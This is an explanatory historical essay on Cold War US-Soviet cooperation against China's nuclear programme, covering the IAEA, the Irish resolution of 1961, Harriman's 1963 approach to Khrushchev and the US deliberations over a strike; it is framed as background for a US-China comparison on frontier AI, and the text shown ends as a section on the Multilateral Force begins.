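# Cold War superpower cooperation against third-country nuclear weapons programmes, and whether the United States and China could do the same for frontier AI

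## What cooperation between nuclear rivals means, and how it began by 1961

During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union armed themselves against each other with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons, but sometimes worked together to keep such weapons from other states. They negotiated the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, shared a warning about a suspected test site in South Africa, and more than once raised with each other the possibility of an attack on China's nuclear plants. Policy meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons is called nonproliferation, and a third country is any state, other than the two rivals, whose programme they want to stop or limit. This history is also relevant to whether the United States and China could do something similar when third countries try to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day.

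### What a weapons programme needs

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and a state can make it in two ways. The first is to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, while most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent and a weapon needs around 90 per cent. Enrichment plants in the 1950s used gaseous diffusion, in which uranium hexafluoride gas is pumped through thousands of porous barriers that the lighter molecules, those containing uranium-235, cross slightly faster. The second way is to run a reactor on uranium, which converts part of the fuel into plutonium, and then to dissolve the spent fuel and extract the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. Both routes begin with equipment that a country may also want for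 electricity or research, so a government can go a long way towards a bomb before its intentions are clear.

Outsiders can misjudge which route to a bomb a country has taken. In 1963 American analysts identified a reactor at Baotou in northern China from U-2 spy-plane photographs and concluded that the first Chinese bomb would use plutonium. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr 2014) draws on declassified files to describe how the test of 16 October 1964 startled them. The device used highly enriched uranium from a diffusion plant at Lanzhou, which the analysts knew about but did not think could produce enough in time.

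The test site had been easier to interpret. Satellite photographs revealed it that summer, and on 29 September the State Department announced that a Chinese explosion was coming. A remote clearing with a tower or a deep shaft, ringed by instrument bunkers, has hardly any civilian purpose, so it is much better evidence of a weapons programme than a reactor is. But a government that prepares a test site already has its fissile material or expects it soon, so whoever spots the site may have only weeks or months to act.

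Safeguards are a system of accounting and inspection meant to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. The operator of a plant keeps records of its nuclear material, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare those records with what they can count, weigh and seal. Inspectors cannot stop a government that is determined to divert material, and in routine inspections they see only the plants and material that it has placed under safeguards.

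The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states. It bars all other members from acquiring nuclear weapons and requires them to accept safeguards. In return, it promises them access to peaceful nuclear technology and commits the five nuclear-weapon states to negotiate on disarmament.

### Five degrees of cooperation

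Limits that rivals place on their own arsenals differ from measures against third countries, although the same diplomats often handled both. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Open Skies in July 1955, a plan for American and Soviet aircraft to fly over each other's territory, to reduce the danger that each power posed to the other. The moratorium on nuclear testing between 1958 and 1961 had the same aim. A promise to keep warheads out of West German hands, by contrast, concerns a third country's arsenal. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study from an American research organisation, compares three efforts at cooperation. Open Skies failed, the test moratorium held for a while and then failed, and the bargain over nuclear sharing in NATO that led to the NPT succeeded. Three cases prove little, but it is suggestive that the one success restrained other states more than it restrained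 the two powers. Test bans belong to both categories, because they also bind states that have not yet tested a weapon.

Cooperation against a third country's programme can range from a tip-off to a bombing raid. It takes five forms, which can be ranked roughly by how much the rivals must commit.

- Exchange of information: one power tells the other what it knows or suspects about a third country. In August 1977 Moscow warned Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert.
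- Parallel action: after exchanging information, the two powers press the third country separately to the same end. Both put pressure on South Africa after that warning, each in its own way.
- Common rules: both powers accept and promote rules that third countries are to follow. The NPT is the main example.
- Acquiescence in force: one power agrees not to oppose the other's attack. A Soviet diplomat seemed to be testing for this in 1969, when he asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear plants.
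- Joint action: the two powers plan and carry out measures together, up to and including force. Some in the Kennedy administration hoped that Moscow might team up with them against China's programme, as Burr's documents show, and it never did.

The examples of acquiescence and joint action are a question and a hope, and neither became an agreement. Much of the confusion in accounts of this history comes from treating one side's proposals as things both sides agreed to or did. The ranking is also rough, since common rules can take years to negotiate, while acquiescence may need only a brief signal of consent. Acquiescence ranks higher because it is riskier. A government that stands aside while its rival bombs a third country shares the blame for the consequences and has to explain itself to its own allies.

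### Atoms for Peace, and a bomb for China

The United States and the Soviet Union first discussed international control of atomic energy, but failed to agree. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed that a new international body control atomic research and production. The Soviet Union, unwilling to give up its right to build a bomb, made a counter-proposal, and the talks turned into a quarrel. Both powers then guarded their secrets, even from allies. When Mao Zedong visited Moscow in early 1950, Stalin showed him a film of the first Soviet test and offered to protect China with Soviet weapons, but offered no help in building Chinese ones.

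The United States broke with nuclear secrecy on 8 December 1953, when Eisenhower (1953) gave his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the UN General Assembly. He assumed that other nations, "possibly all others", would eventually learn what several already knew about the atom. He proposed that the governments chiefly involved, including the Soviet Union, contribute uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international agency, which would leave them slightly less for bombs. The agency would store and guard the material and allot it to medicine, agriculture and electricity. Eisenhower saw it as a particular merit of the plan that it could start without prior agreement on worldwide inspection.

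The pool of nuclear material stayed small. Lewis Strauss, Eisenhower's senior nuclear official, doubted that contributions would ever be large enough to matter, and according to an essay in the magazine Persuasion, the two powers never made any jointly. The programme did spread reactors, training and know-how. The essay blames it for weapons efforts in a long list of countries, but that list is too broad because it includes Britain and the Soviet Union, which had both tested bombs before Eisenhower's speech. India is a stronger example, since it benefited greatly from the programme and later became a nuclear power.

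Soviet aid went further, because it extended to weapons. It began slowly, according to Shen and Xia (2012), two historians who worked from Chinese and Russian archives and interviews. In October 1954 Mao told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that he was interested in nuclear weapons and hoped for help. Khrushchev, caught unprepared, answered that Soviet protection made the expense unnecessary, and offered a small research reactor. On 15 January 1955 the Chinese leadership approved a weapons programme, codenamed 02. Two days later Moscow announced aid in the peaceful use of atomic energy for China and several East European states. China therefore had a military use for this peaceful aid from the start, whatever the Soviet Union intended.

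Soviet engineers helped to build a heavy-water research reactor and a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, outside Beijing. Chinese physicists worked at Dubna, near Moscow, in a joint institute of the socialist states for which China paid a fifth of the costs. Then, on 15 October 1957, the two governments signed an agreement on "new technology for national defence" that dropped the pretence of civilian purpose. The Soviet Union undertook to provide:

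- a teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints;
- industrial equipment for enriching uranium, and the uranium hexafluoride to start the plant;
- sample missiles and technical help in producing them;
- assistance in designing a test site and in training specialists to conduct a test.

Together with the other Soviet agreements, this covered both routes to fissile material. According to the Nuclear Museum, a Soviet delegation came to Beijing in June 1958 to explain to Chinese scientists how to make a nuclear weapon. A former vice-minister of the Chinese ministry that ran the nuclear industry said it had more than 1,000 Soviet specialists; Russian sources give 640.

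Historians differ on why Khrushchev helped China develop nuclear weapons. Victor Gobarev, writing earlier, described him as the last romantic believer in world revolution, who considered China his most important ally and only gradually realised that Mao might turn the weapons on the Soviet Union. Shen and Xia point to a more immediate motive, his need for support from other communist leaders after he expelled his rivals from the party's Central Committee in June 1957. Mao backed him at once, and within weeks Moscow agreed to requests it had been putting off. The timing favours their account, although they infer Khrushchev's personal decision from the sequence of events and do not quote a document in which he explains it.

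The gratitude lasted about a year. In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, without consulting Moscow, and Khrushchev began to fear that Mao was too belligerent to be trusted with nuclear weapons. *Between aid and restriction*, by Shen and Xia, dates his withdrawal of the promise of the model bomb to June 1959. By August 1960 he had recalled every Soviet specialist on the Chinese weapons programme. Helping China build a bomb also conflicted with Soviet diplomacy. Since before the 1957 agreement, Moscow had been proposing a ban on nuclear tests, and a Chinese bomb would complicate any such talks.

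Shen and Xia conclude that the Soviet withdrawal may have slowed China's programme considerably, but did not change Mao's purpose and perhaps strengthened it. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) argues that the split put the programme on a successful course that continued dependence on Moscow would have made unlikely. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the uranium in China's first bomb came from the kind of diffusion plant for which Moscow had promised equipment in 1957. China began to rely on itself only after years of Soviet training, designs and machinery, so the episode is a poor test of what suppliers can achieve by refusing a country nuclear technology from the start.

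Washington learned of the break by late 1960, but it did not know the full extent of the Soviet aid that had preceded it. In March 1963 the CIA reported a statement, apparently by a Soviet official, that this aid had not covered the construction of a diffusion plant. The statement is hard to reconcile with the terms of the 1957 agreement. The American analysts who expected China to build a plutonium bomb had no reliable account of what the Soviet Union had given it.

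### Why the rivals shared, and then built an agency

*Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019), by the political scientists Jeff Colgan and Nicholas Miller, explains all this by the superpowers' competition for followers. It argues that each superpower led a hierarchy of lesser states whose loyalty it had to keep, and that what one did for its followers affected what the other had to offer. The article distinguishes three mechanisms, which the Watson Institute (2019) at Brown University summarises. The first was competitive shaming, in which Soviet propaganda shamed the United States before its clients and potential clients, and the United States responded with Atoms for Peace. The second was outbidding, in which Moscow started its own sharing programme to offer more. The third was cooperation between the superpowers, which began when both saw that shared technology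 might weaken their control over their followers, and which led to the IAEA as a way to limit that risk.

The argument that rivalry between the blocs led the superpowers to give away nuclear technology fits the public offers well. Moscow announced its atomic aid to China and Eastern Europe thirteen months after Eisenhower's speech, in much the same language of peaceful use. The argument fits the secret agreement of October 1957, the most dangerous nuclear gift of the decade, less well. Washington was not offering China bomb designs to win its loyalty, and a secret gift could not impress other countries. Politics within the communist bloc explains the agreement better, because Khrushchev was courting China to secure his own position in Moscow and in the communist world.

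The IAEA presents a similar difficulty. The negotiations that created it were long and orderly. The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged notes in 1954, six governments met in Geneva in August 1955, twelve nations discussed the draft statute in Washington in 1956, and a larger conference in New York approved the text unanimously that October. The agency began work in 1957. *The Cold War, the developing world*, an article based on archives in several countries, describes American-Soviet understanding during the talks as "at times strikingly good". The sharper division was often between states that produced uranium and states that expected to receive the agency's help. Many developing countries feared an "atomic colonialism" in which countries that already had the technology would inspect those that did not.

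The two governments had a good understanding but not a common aim. Holloway (2016), in *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, finds that Moscow met Eisenhower's speech with scepticism and joined the talks to gain political influence and scientific contacts, and to prevent the United States from dominating peaceful nuclear energy worldwide. It backed India and other developing countries in opposing safeguards. It also signed the agreement with China on 15 October 1957, while a Soviet delegation was attending the IAEA's first General Conference in Vienna. A government that wanted the agency chiefly as a barrier to new nuclear powers is unlikely to have done either. Colgan and Miller's third mechanism, cooperation to hold followers down, describes Soviet behaviour better after the break with China than before it.

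The resulting safeguards were weak. Under its statute, the agency could inspect projects it had assisted, and others only if the governments concerned asked it to. No member had to declare all its nuclear plants, and a country could build a separate facility with its own resources and keep inspectors out. The first general safeguards rules, which the agency adopted in 1961, applied only to reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts. The People's Republic of China, whose programme would soon worry both founders, was not a member. Still, the two powers had created an institution with trained inspectors and a legal basis for inspection, which became valuable once later agreements expanded what the inspectors could inspect.

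### The Irish resolution of 1961

Ireland, a small neutral country, proposed a rule against the spread of the weapons themselves. Its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, had been bringing drafts to the UN General Assembly since the late 1950s. The Soviet bloc was lukewarm at first. In the 1959 debate, according to the Assembly's record, the Czechoslovak delegate answered that Soviet proposals for general and complete disarmament would settle the problem anyway. In December 1960 the Assembly adopted an Irish text by 68 votes to none, with 26 abstentions. The text called only for voluntary restraint until governments could negotiate something permanent.

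The 1961 Irish draft resolution called for an international agreement under which nuclear powers would promise not to give other states control of their weapons or the information needed to make them, and states without nuclear weapons would promise not to make or acquire them. *Report from Seán Ronan to Con Cremin (Dublin)* (Ronan, 1961), an Irish diplomat's confidential account of the negotiations, describes how he and his colleagues got both superpowers to accept the draft. It helped that each had mentioned the subject in its own disarmament declaration that year. To suit Moscow, the Irish moved the reference to inspection and control from the operative text to the preamble. To suit Washington, they left out any ban on stationing nuclear weapons in allied countries. France, which had tested its first bomb the year before, would have abstained in a vote, so the Irish arranged for the chairman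 to declare the text adopted by acclamation. The full General Assembly adopted it on 4 December 1961 as resolution 1665.

American support depended on leaving alone the weapons that US forces kept in Europe, as the vote on a Swedish draft in the same session shows. The draft would have had the UN ask countries on what terms they might refuse to receive nuclear weapons on their territory on behalf of any other state. The United States, Britain and several NATO allies voted against it because it affected those weapons. The Irish resolution avoided that dispute by referring to "control" of the weapons. American officers kept custody of the warheads in West Germany, so the United States could say that it had not relinquished control. The two powers still disagreed about West Germany, the country that mattered most to Moscow. The Ukrainian foreign minister, speaking for the Soviet bloc, supported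 the resolution but saw no difference between moving weapons onto an ally's soil and giving up control of them, and he attacked West Germany as a "hot bed of aggression".

On the scale of cooperation, resolution 1665 was a promise to write common rules, and like other General Assembly resolutions it was not binding. According to an Irish cabinet memorandum (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1964), Aiken still regarded it as the basic roadmap for a treaty, and the negotiators of the NPT later built on its division of duties between nuclear and non-nuclear states. But in 1961 it gave states no way to deal with a particular programme. During the debate, Iraq accused Israel of building, with French help, a reactor that could be used for weapons. Israel's delegate replied that the research was peaceful, and Ronan reports no further discussion of it.

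The People's Republic of China had no seat at the UN, so it took no part in the acclamation, but its position was already public. In October 1961, seven weeks before the vote, the CIA's daily bulletin quoted the Chinese chief of staff, Luo Ruiqing, as saying that his country would not let a test ban "cheat" it of a nuclear arsenal. The bulletin contrasted Soviet worry about the spread of nuclear weapons with the Chinese foreign minister's view that war would become less likely if more countries had them.

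## Kennedy's approach to Moscow about China's bomb, 1961–1964

When China's leaders rejected a test ban in 1961, Washington could see very little of the nuclear programme they were protecting. American satellites had only begun photographing China in August 1960, and the main plants were so far inland that U-2 spy planes could hardly reach them. In December 1960 American intelligence analysts called their evidence "fragmentary" and guessed that a first test would most probably come in 1963. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) traces the growth in coverage from declassified files. CORONA reconnaissance satellites flew 24 missions between January 1961 and June 1963, and Chinese Nationalist pilots flew CIA U-2s over the mainland from Taiwan.

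Analysts still misread much of the reconnaissance photography. In July 1963 officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), which worked on American policy for arms talks, judged that the diffusion plant at Lanzhou could hold only about 1,800 of the 4,000 compressor stages needed to make weapons-grade uranium. The intelligence agencies, still expecting China to use plutonium, thought a test was possible in early 1964 but more likely in late 1964 or 1965. But Lanzhou produced its first satisfactory highly enriched uranium in January 1964. The supposed reactor at Baotou was a fuel plant that made uranium tetrafluoride, an intermediate product on the way to enriched uranium. The Americans therefore did not know in 1963 which buildings to target in a preventive strike, an attack meant to destroy a capability before it becomes a threat.

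Walt Rostow, an adviser to President John F. Kennedy, recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s", although nobody in the government had yet produced a comprehensive study of what a nuclear China would do. Kennedy raised the subject with Khrushchev at their Vienna summit in June 1961, but Khrushchev showed no interest. On 10 January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told the CIA director, John McCone, that the president would find a nuclear China "intolerable" and wanted to be ready for "some form of action" unless China gave up its programme. Twelve days later Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main purpose of the test-ban talks with Moscow was to halt or delay China's bomb.

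W. Averell Harriman, a diplomat whose experience went back to the Roosevelt administration, wrote to Kennedy the next day to suggest a bargain. Moscow feared a nuclear-armed Germany as much as Washington feared a nuclear-armed China, and Harriman thought the two governments could address both fears through agreements on testing and on the spread of weapons. Together, he wrote, they could compel China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary". Burr and Richelson (2001), who published the letter in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, see in it a theme that became prominent in American thinking over the next two years.

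### Force with and without Moscow

In February 1963 Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, how to persuade or coerce China into signing a test ban. Their reply of 29 April listed diplomacy and propaganda first, then sabotage, an invasion by Chinese Nationalists, a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea to put pressure on China's border, conventional air raids on nuclear plants, and a tactical nuclear strike on a selected target. General Curtis LeMay, who signed the covering memorandum as acting chairman, nonetheless called overt force "unrealistic". China might sign under duress and then ignore the treaty, and the United States would risk retaliation, escalation and hostile opinion abroad if it acted alone.

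The Chiefs expected blockades and conventional attacks to work better if Moscow took part or at least approved. If American aircraft bombed the nuclear plants, they wrote, Soviet help could be "the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence" by China. The Sino-Soviet alliance treaty of 1950 helps to explain why, since an American raid might otherwise draw in the Soviet Union. If the Chinese government knew that Moscow had consented, it would have to give way or fight alone. But the Chiefs doubted that Moscow would be interested in cooperating.

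On 17 May, Bundy had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and suggested a "private and serious exchange of views" on the Chinese programme. Dobrynin instead raised the Multilateral Force (MLF), the American plan for a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles, owned and crewed jointly by several allies. He said the plan did not make it easier for his government to deal with China's nuclear ambitions. Bundy answered that the fleet would bind West Germany to NATO and keep it from risky ventures of its own, but Dobrynin would not discuss China.

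On 10 June Kennedy announced that Khrushchev would receive an American envoy to discuss a test ban, and chose Harriman for the mission. Arthur Barber, one of Nitze's assistants, prepared a paper for it called "Aborting the CHICOM Nuclear Capability" ("ChiCom" was official shorthand for Chinese Communist). The paper set out steps that began with political persuasion, led by the Soviet Union, and ended with American and Soviet aircraft jointly bombing a "minimum complex" of Chinese installations. The bombing would have been joint action in the fullest sense, but it was only an option in an American briefing book. Barber thought Moscow would never support joint action unless Washington dropped the MLF or changed it substantially.

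At a White House meeting on 21 June, Kennedy asked how to handle China in the Moscow talks. William Foster, the director of ACDA, replied that if the two powers could get together, the Chinese could be handled "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities". Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recorded the remark in his journal, but the State Department omitted it when it published the entry. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) restores the passage, interprets the "drop" as a bombing, and questions how anyone could have staged such an accident in the interior of China.

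At a cabinet meeting in the weeks before the mission, Kennedy also raised the possibility of giving up the MLF in return, as part of an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. Bundy saw the MLF as a bargaining point. Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved, and Kennedy did not press the matter. Harriman therefore went to Moscow with a large request but without the concession Barber considered essential.

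### Harriman's question and Khrushchev's answer

According to Bruce's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*, Harriman stopped in London on the way and won British agreement that he should raise China with Khrushchev alone, because the subject was so sensitive. He and the British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, had their first meeting with Khrushchev on 15 July. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks, Khrushchev refused any inspections, withdrawing his earlier offer of two or three, so the Western negotiators settled for a partial ban that needed none.

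That same day Washington sent Harriman an instruction from Kennedy about China. Even small nuclear forces in Chinese hands, the president wrote, "could be very dangerous to us all". Harriman was to find out what Khrushchev thought of limiting or stopping China's programme, and whether he would agree "either to take Soviet action or to accept U.S. action". Kennedy thus had in mind either Soviet action alone or American action that Moscow accepted. His wording did not mention the joint operation that Barber had described. The approach was an informal sounding and committed Kennedy to nothing.

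In his *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* of 18 July, Harriman reported that he had been using the subject of an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons "to hammer away at China", but that Khrushchev and his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had brushed it aside several times. He proposed to play the subject down because he expected the Soviet side to respond by raising the MLF and American weapons in Europe, which would force him to retreat.

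The negotiators initialled the test ban on 25 July, and Khrushchev received Harriman the next day. Burr and Richelson, drawing on the embassy's telegram of 27 July, report that Khrushchev said he could not agree to isolate China as long as France held out against the treaty. He played down the quarrel with Beijing and rejected Harriman's view that a nuclear China could threaten the Soviet Union. He said the Chinese would become "more restrained" once they had the bomb, because whoever lacked such weapons "was the one who shouted the loudest". Taiwan Today recounts that Harriman, back from Moscow, said on 29 July that Khrushchev had told him China's bomb was a long way off.

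Khrushchev had declined to take Soviet action. Kennedy had also asked whether he would tolerate American action, and Khrushchev does not seem to have answered, because he would not admit that there was a problem.

### A treaty aimed at a country outside it

The Limited Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed it in Moscow on 5 August 1963, and it entered into force on 10 October. Harriman believed that Khrushchev wanted it mainly for his struggle with China over the leadership of world communism. In his telegram of 18 July, Harriman argued that Khrushchev could not get the Chinese to join, so he would collect as many other signatures as possible and leave China isolated on an issue that aroused strong feelings in poorer countries. If Harriman was right, the treaty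 let Khrushchev put public pressure on Beijing while he refused to discuss such pressure in private.

Kennedy hoped for the same pressure, since China would offend the governments it hoped to lead if it tested after most of the world had renounced testing. The treaty also barred its parties from helping anyone else carry out the tests it banned, but this mattered less because Moscow had already withdrawn its specialists from China.

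But the test ban treaty bound only the states that joined it, and China refused to join. It did not require members to punish an outsider that tested, and it did not ban anything a country does before its first explosion, such as enriching uranium or designing a bomb. Kennedy saw that a Chinese test could instead put pressure on the United States. In late June he told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that once the Chinese tested, the United States would have to resume testing too. Macmillan suggested sending Beijing a joint note with the Russians. China exploded its first device on a tower in the open air, which the treaty forbade its members to do, but the United States stayed in the treaty.

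An agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons had the same weakness. In December 1963 Rusk told the Canadian foreign minister that American interest in one was "95%" because of Communist China, as Burr documents. Two months earlier he had told his French counterpart that the United States would not sign unless China did, according to a cable to Australia's Department of External Affairs (1963). China could therefore block the agreement by refusing to join. When Gromyko met Kennedy on 10 October, he went a little further than Khrushchev had, acknowledging that such an agreement would make China's political situation "more difficult and delicate". Of the Soviet statements to American officials in these years, this came closest to endorsing pressure on Beijing.

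### Planning without a partner

American officials continued to consider force after Khrushchev's answer. On 31 July 1963 William Bundy, a Pentagon official and McGeorge's brother, secretly asked the Joint Chiefs for a contingency plan for a conventional attack that would cause the "severest impact and delay" to the Chinese programme. At a press conference the next day, Kennedy spoke of a "menacing situation" and of "steps" to lessen it.

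In September Kennedy turned to an old ally, the Chinese Nationalists. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of their leader Chiang Kai-shek and the head of his security services, came to Washington and proposed that Nationalist commandos raid the nuclear plants with American transport and technical help. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could be flown as far as Baotou without their planes being shot down. He did not want to repeat the failed 1961 Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba, which he thought had rested "more on hope than on realistic appraisals". McCone and Chiang nevertheless set up a joint group to study raids on nuclear sites.

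By mid-December the Joint Chiefs had a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many sorties that they suggested studying a nuclear one. General Maxwell Taylor, by then their chairman, also had a paper on unconventional warfare against the programme. William Bundy was not sure that anything of this kind was "really feasible", but he suggested that the committee overseeing CIA covert action look into it.

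### What Kennedy meant by "action"

Historians disagree about how far Kennedy intended to go. In 1988 Gordon Chang published the first documented account of the administration's interest in using force. He, and later Burr and Richelson, read the instruction to Harriman as an attempt to enlist Moscow in political and, if necessary, military measures. Lawrence Freedman argues that the president had no specific idea in mind and was not really pressing for a strike. McGeorge Bundy, who had made the first approach to Dobrynin, dismissed it all in 1988 as "talk, not serious planning or real intent".

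The wording of the instruction gives Chang some support. Washington could denounce China or refuse to trade with it without Soviet consent. The reference to American action that Khrushchev would have to "accept" makes most sense if the action might otherwise have led Moscow to defend its ally, which suggests force or the threat of it. Harriman, who was to put the question, had written in January about taking out the facilities, and the papers for his mission included Barber's discussion of air strikes.

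Yet Kennedy named no target, date or type of operation, and he asked about "limiting" the programme as well as preventing it. Neither Chang's account nor Burr and Richelson's depends on an attack plan having been ready in July, and William Bundy asked for one only after Khrushchev had refused. The most vivid lines come from Foster, and the phrase "accidental drop" was his own. In an August 1964 interview, nine months after Kennedy's assassination, he recalled the president thinking aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese plants, and said that Kennedy would have given up the MLF in return for Soviet help. A rough transcript of the 21 June 1963 meeting exists, but Burr reported in 2014 that it was still classified.

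The documents suggest that Kennedy wanted to know whether Moscow would permit force but had not decided to use it. This reading is closer to Freedman's on the state of Kennedy's plans and to Chang's on what he was prepared to consider. Bundy's dismissal is hard to accept because the Pentagon and the CIA later studied attacks, with McCone personally involved and Bundy himself pressing them to do so.

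### Robert Johnson's case against a strike

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council, supplied the missing analysis in a long study of October 1963. He argued that a Chinese bomb would not alter the real balance of power in Asia. Because the United States could devastate China and China could not do the same, he expected Chinese leaders to remain cautious and to want nuclear weapons chiefly to deter an attack. He worried more that China's neighbours might accommodate Beijing, or that India might build its own bomb.

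His study of 14 April 1964, the State Department's *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action*, compared four methods of using force. An open American air attack would take a great many sorties. A Nationalist air raid would need help that Washington could not disguise. Using agents inside China was impossible because none were available. A team of about 100 Nationalist saboteurs, dropped by air, could badly damage a plant but not completely destroy it.

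Johnson granted that success would have real benefits, since it would remove India's immediate reason for a bomb and perhaps Japan's. Against that he set four objections:

- the United States might not have found all the plants that mattered;
- China would rebuild, probably underground and behind better air defences, so an attack would buy perhaps four or five years;
- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases;
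- an unprovoked attack would look like aggression, and Chinese propaganda could present it as a racist attempt to keep non-white countries weak.

His own study illustrated the objection about intelligence, because he thought Lanzhou was "incomplete and possibly incompleteable" three months after it had begun to produce highly enriched uranium. He concluded that force made sense only as part of a response to major Chinese aggression.

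Johnson also considered whether treaties could make a strike acceptable. He thought world opinion might tolerate action against a country that openly flouted treaties on nonproliferation and on an inspected halt to the production of nuclear material, if nearly all states had joined them. But China would probably have tested by the time such treaties existed. France was unlikely to join them, and without France the Soviet Union would not support measures that singled out China. Johnson thought it "highly unlikely" that the Soviet Union would acquiesce in an American attack.

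Bundy and his aide Michael Forrestal complained that a summary of Johnson's reasoning "defused the issue too much", because they thought a Chinese bomb would have far greater political consequences. In December 1964 George Rathjens of ACDA objected that Johnson had measured the danger by the overall balance of forces, when the loss of even two or three great cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China. He also thought that Johnson gave too little weight to how a strike would affect other would-be nuclear powers. Rathjens's point about cities was fair, but it applied to missiles that China did not yet have, and the targets for a strike would still have been hard to find.

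Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a Soviet specialist in the State Department, had meanwhile questioned whether the United States should work with Moscow at all. In an October 1963 paper, he argued that it should keep the two communist powers quarrelling by weakening the stronger one and strengthening the weaker. On that view, a modest Chinese force that could reach the Soviet Union but not the United States might even be useful.

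### Lyndon Johnson's decision and the test

In late August 1964, with satellite photographs of the test site at Lop Nur, the CIA still thought, on balance, that China would not test a bomb before the end of the year. On 11 September the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Llewellyn Thompson, a senior American diplomat, that China could test at almost any time. The Soviet estimate in this exchange of information was the more accurate one. CIA analysts noted it but said that the weight of American evidence pointed the other way.

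Four days later Rusk gave lunch to McCone, Bundy and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara. McCone (1964), in his *Memorandum of Discussion at Luncheon*, recorded Rusk's view that a precise date was of no importance for policy, because he knew the test was inevitable and knew of no political action he would take. The four men decided that it was better to let the test happen than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They kept open an attack on the plants in case of military hostilities with China. They also saw several possibilities for joint action with Moscow, which the Los Angeles Times, in *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, quotes from Bundy's memorandum:

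- a warning to China against testing;
- a promise by both powers to give up underground tests as well, and to hold China accountable if it tested in any way;
- an agreement to cooperate in preventive military action.

The proposal on underground tests would have gone further than the Limited Test Ban Treaty, because it combined a complete ban with a threat against a country outside the agreement. President Lyndon Johnson approved the advisers' recommendations later that day. He was running for re-election on a peace platform and did not want a war with China, but he let the approach to Moscow go ahead.

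Rusk was to see Dobrynin soon, and his calendar shows two appointments with the ambassador in the following fortnight, but no American record of a conversation about China survives. McGeorge Bundy raised the subject with Dobrynin on 25 September and proposed, in nearly the words he had used in May 1963, a "private and serious talk about what to do about this problem". Dobrynin now admitted how deep the split with China was and blamed it on Mao's "personal megalomania", but he took a Chinese bomb for granted. He said it had "no importance against the Soviet Union or against the U.S." and that its psychological effect in Asia did not matter to his government.

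Burr and Richelson conclude that this reply effectively settled the argument over direct action. When Richard Helms, a senior CIA official, asked about the Chinese plants that September, White House staff told him to keep his mouth shut. China tested on 16 October. Chiang Kai-shek demanded an attack before China could deliver a bomb, but Johnson reaffirmed American commitments in Asia. A committee of former officials he appointed to study the spread of nuclear weapons considered using force against China but did not recommend it.

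### Why Moscow refused

When Harriman put his question, a Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping had just broken off bitter talks in Moscow, and some Soviet leaders were dismayed at the quarrel. Khrushchev would have found it very hard to justify talking to Washington about action against a fellow socialist state, and a leak would have ruined Soviet standing among the communist parties whose loyalty he and Mao were competing for. These concerns carried somewhat less weight by September 1964. Khrushchev had just threatened to defend the Soviet border in the Far East with "up-to-date weapons of annihilation", and Dobrynin no longer pretended that the alliance was healthy, but the Soviet answer was still no.

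Khrushchev and Dobrynin both said that a Chinese bomb posed no danger, but they were probably less calm than they sounded. Hughes (1963), in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, a State Department intelligence memorandum written after the test-ban talks, found the Soviet leadership clearly opposed to a Chinese bomb, and Moscow had cut off its aid. Soviet leaders could still oppose the bomb without thinking it worth a war. Khrushchev predicted that China would grow more restrained. Robert Johnson was telling the US government much the same thing, and his advice helped dissuade American officials from a strike.

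Distrust also played a part, and Washington did little to reduce it. Dobrynin had linked China to the MLF from the start. The American request looked lopsided to Moscow because the Soviet Union would help disarm its own ally while the United States brought West Germany closer to nuclear weapons. Had Soviet leaders read Sonnenfeldt's paper, they would have learned that an American official hoped to prolong their quarrel with China. Kennedy considered trading away the MLF, but neither Harriman nor Bundy made the offer, so it is impossible to know whether Moscow would have accepted it. The roles were reversed in 1969, when Soviet diplomats sounded out Washington about a strike on China.

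## The Multilateral Force dispute, 1960–1966

The proposed Multilateral Force (MLF) fleet, which neither Harriman nor Bundy offered to trade for Soviet help against China, also held up a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The West German government wanted the fleet before it would renounce nuclear weapons, and the Soviet government would not sign a treaty that allowed it. From 1962 to 1966, American diplomats looked for wording that would satisfy the Soviet government without losing West German support.

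### Twenty-five ships and two hundred missiles

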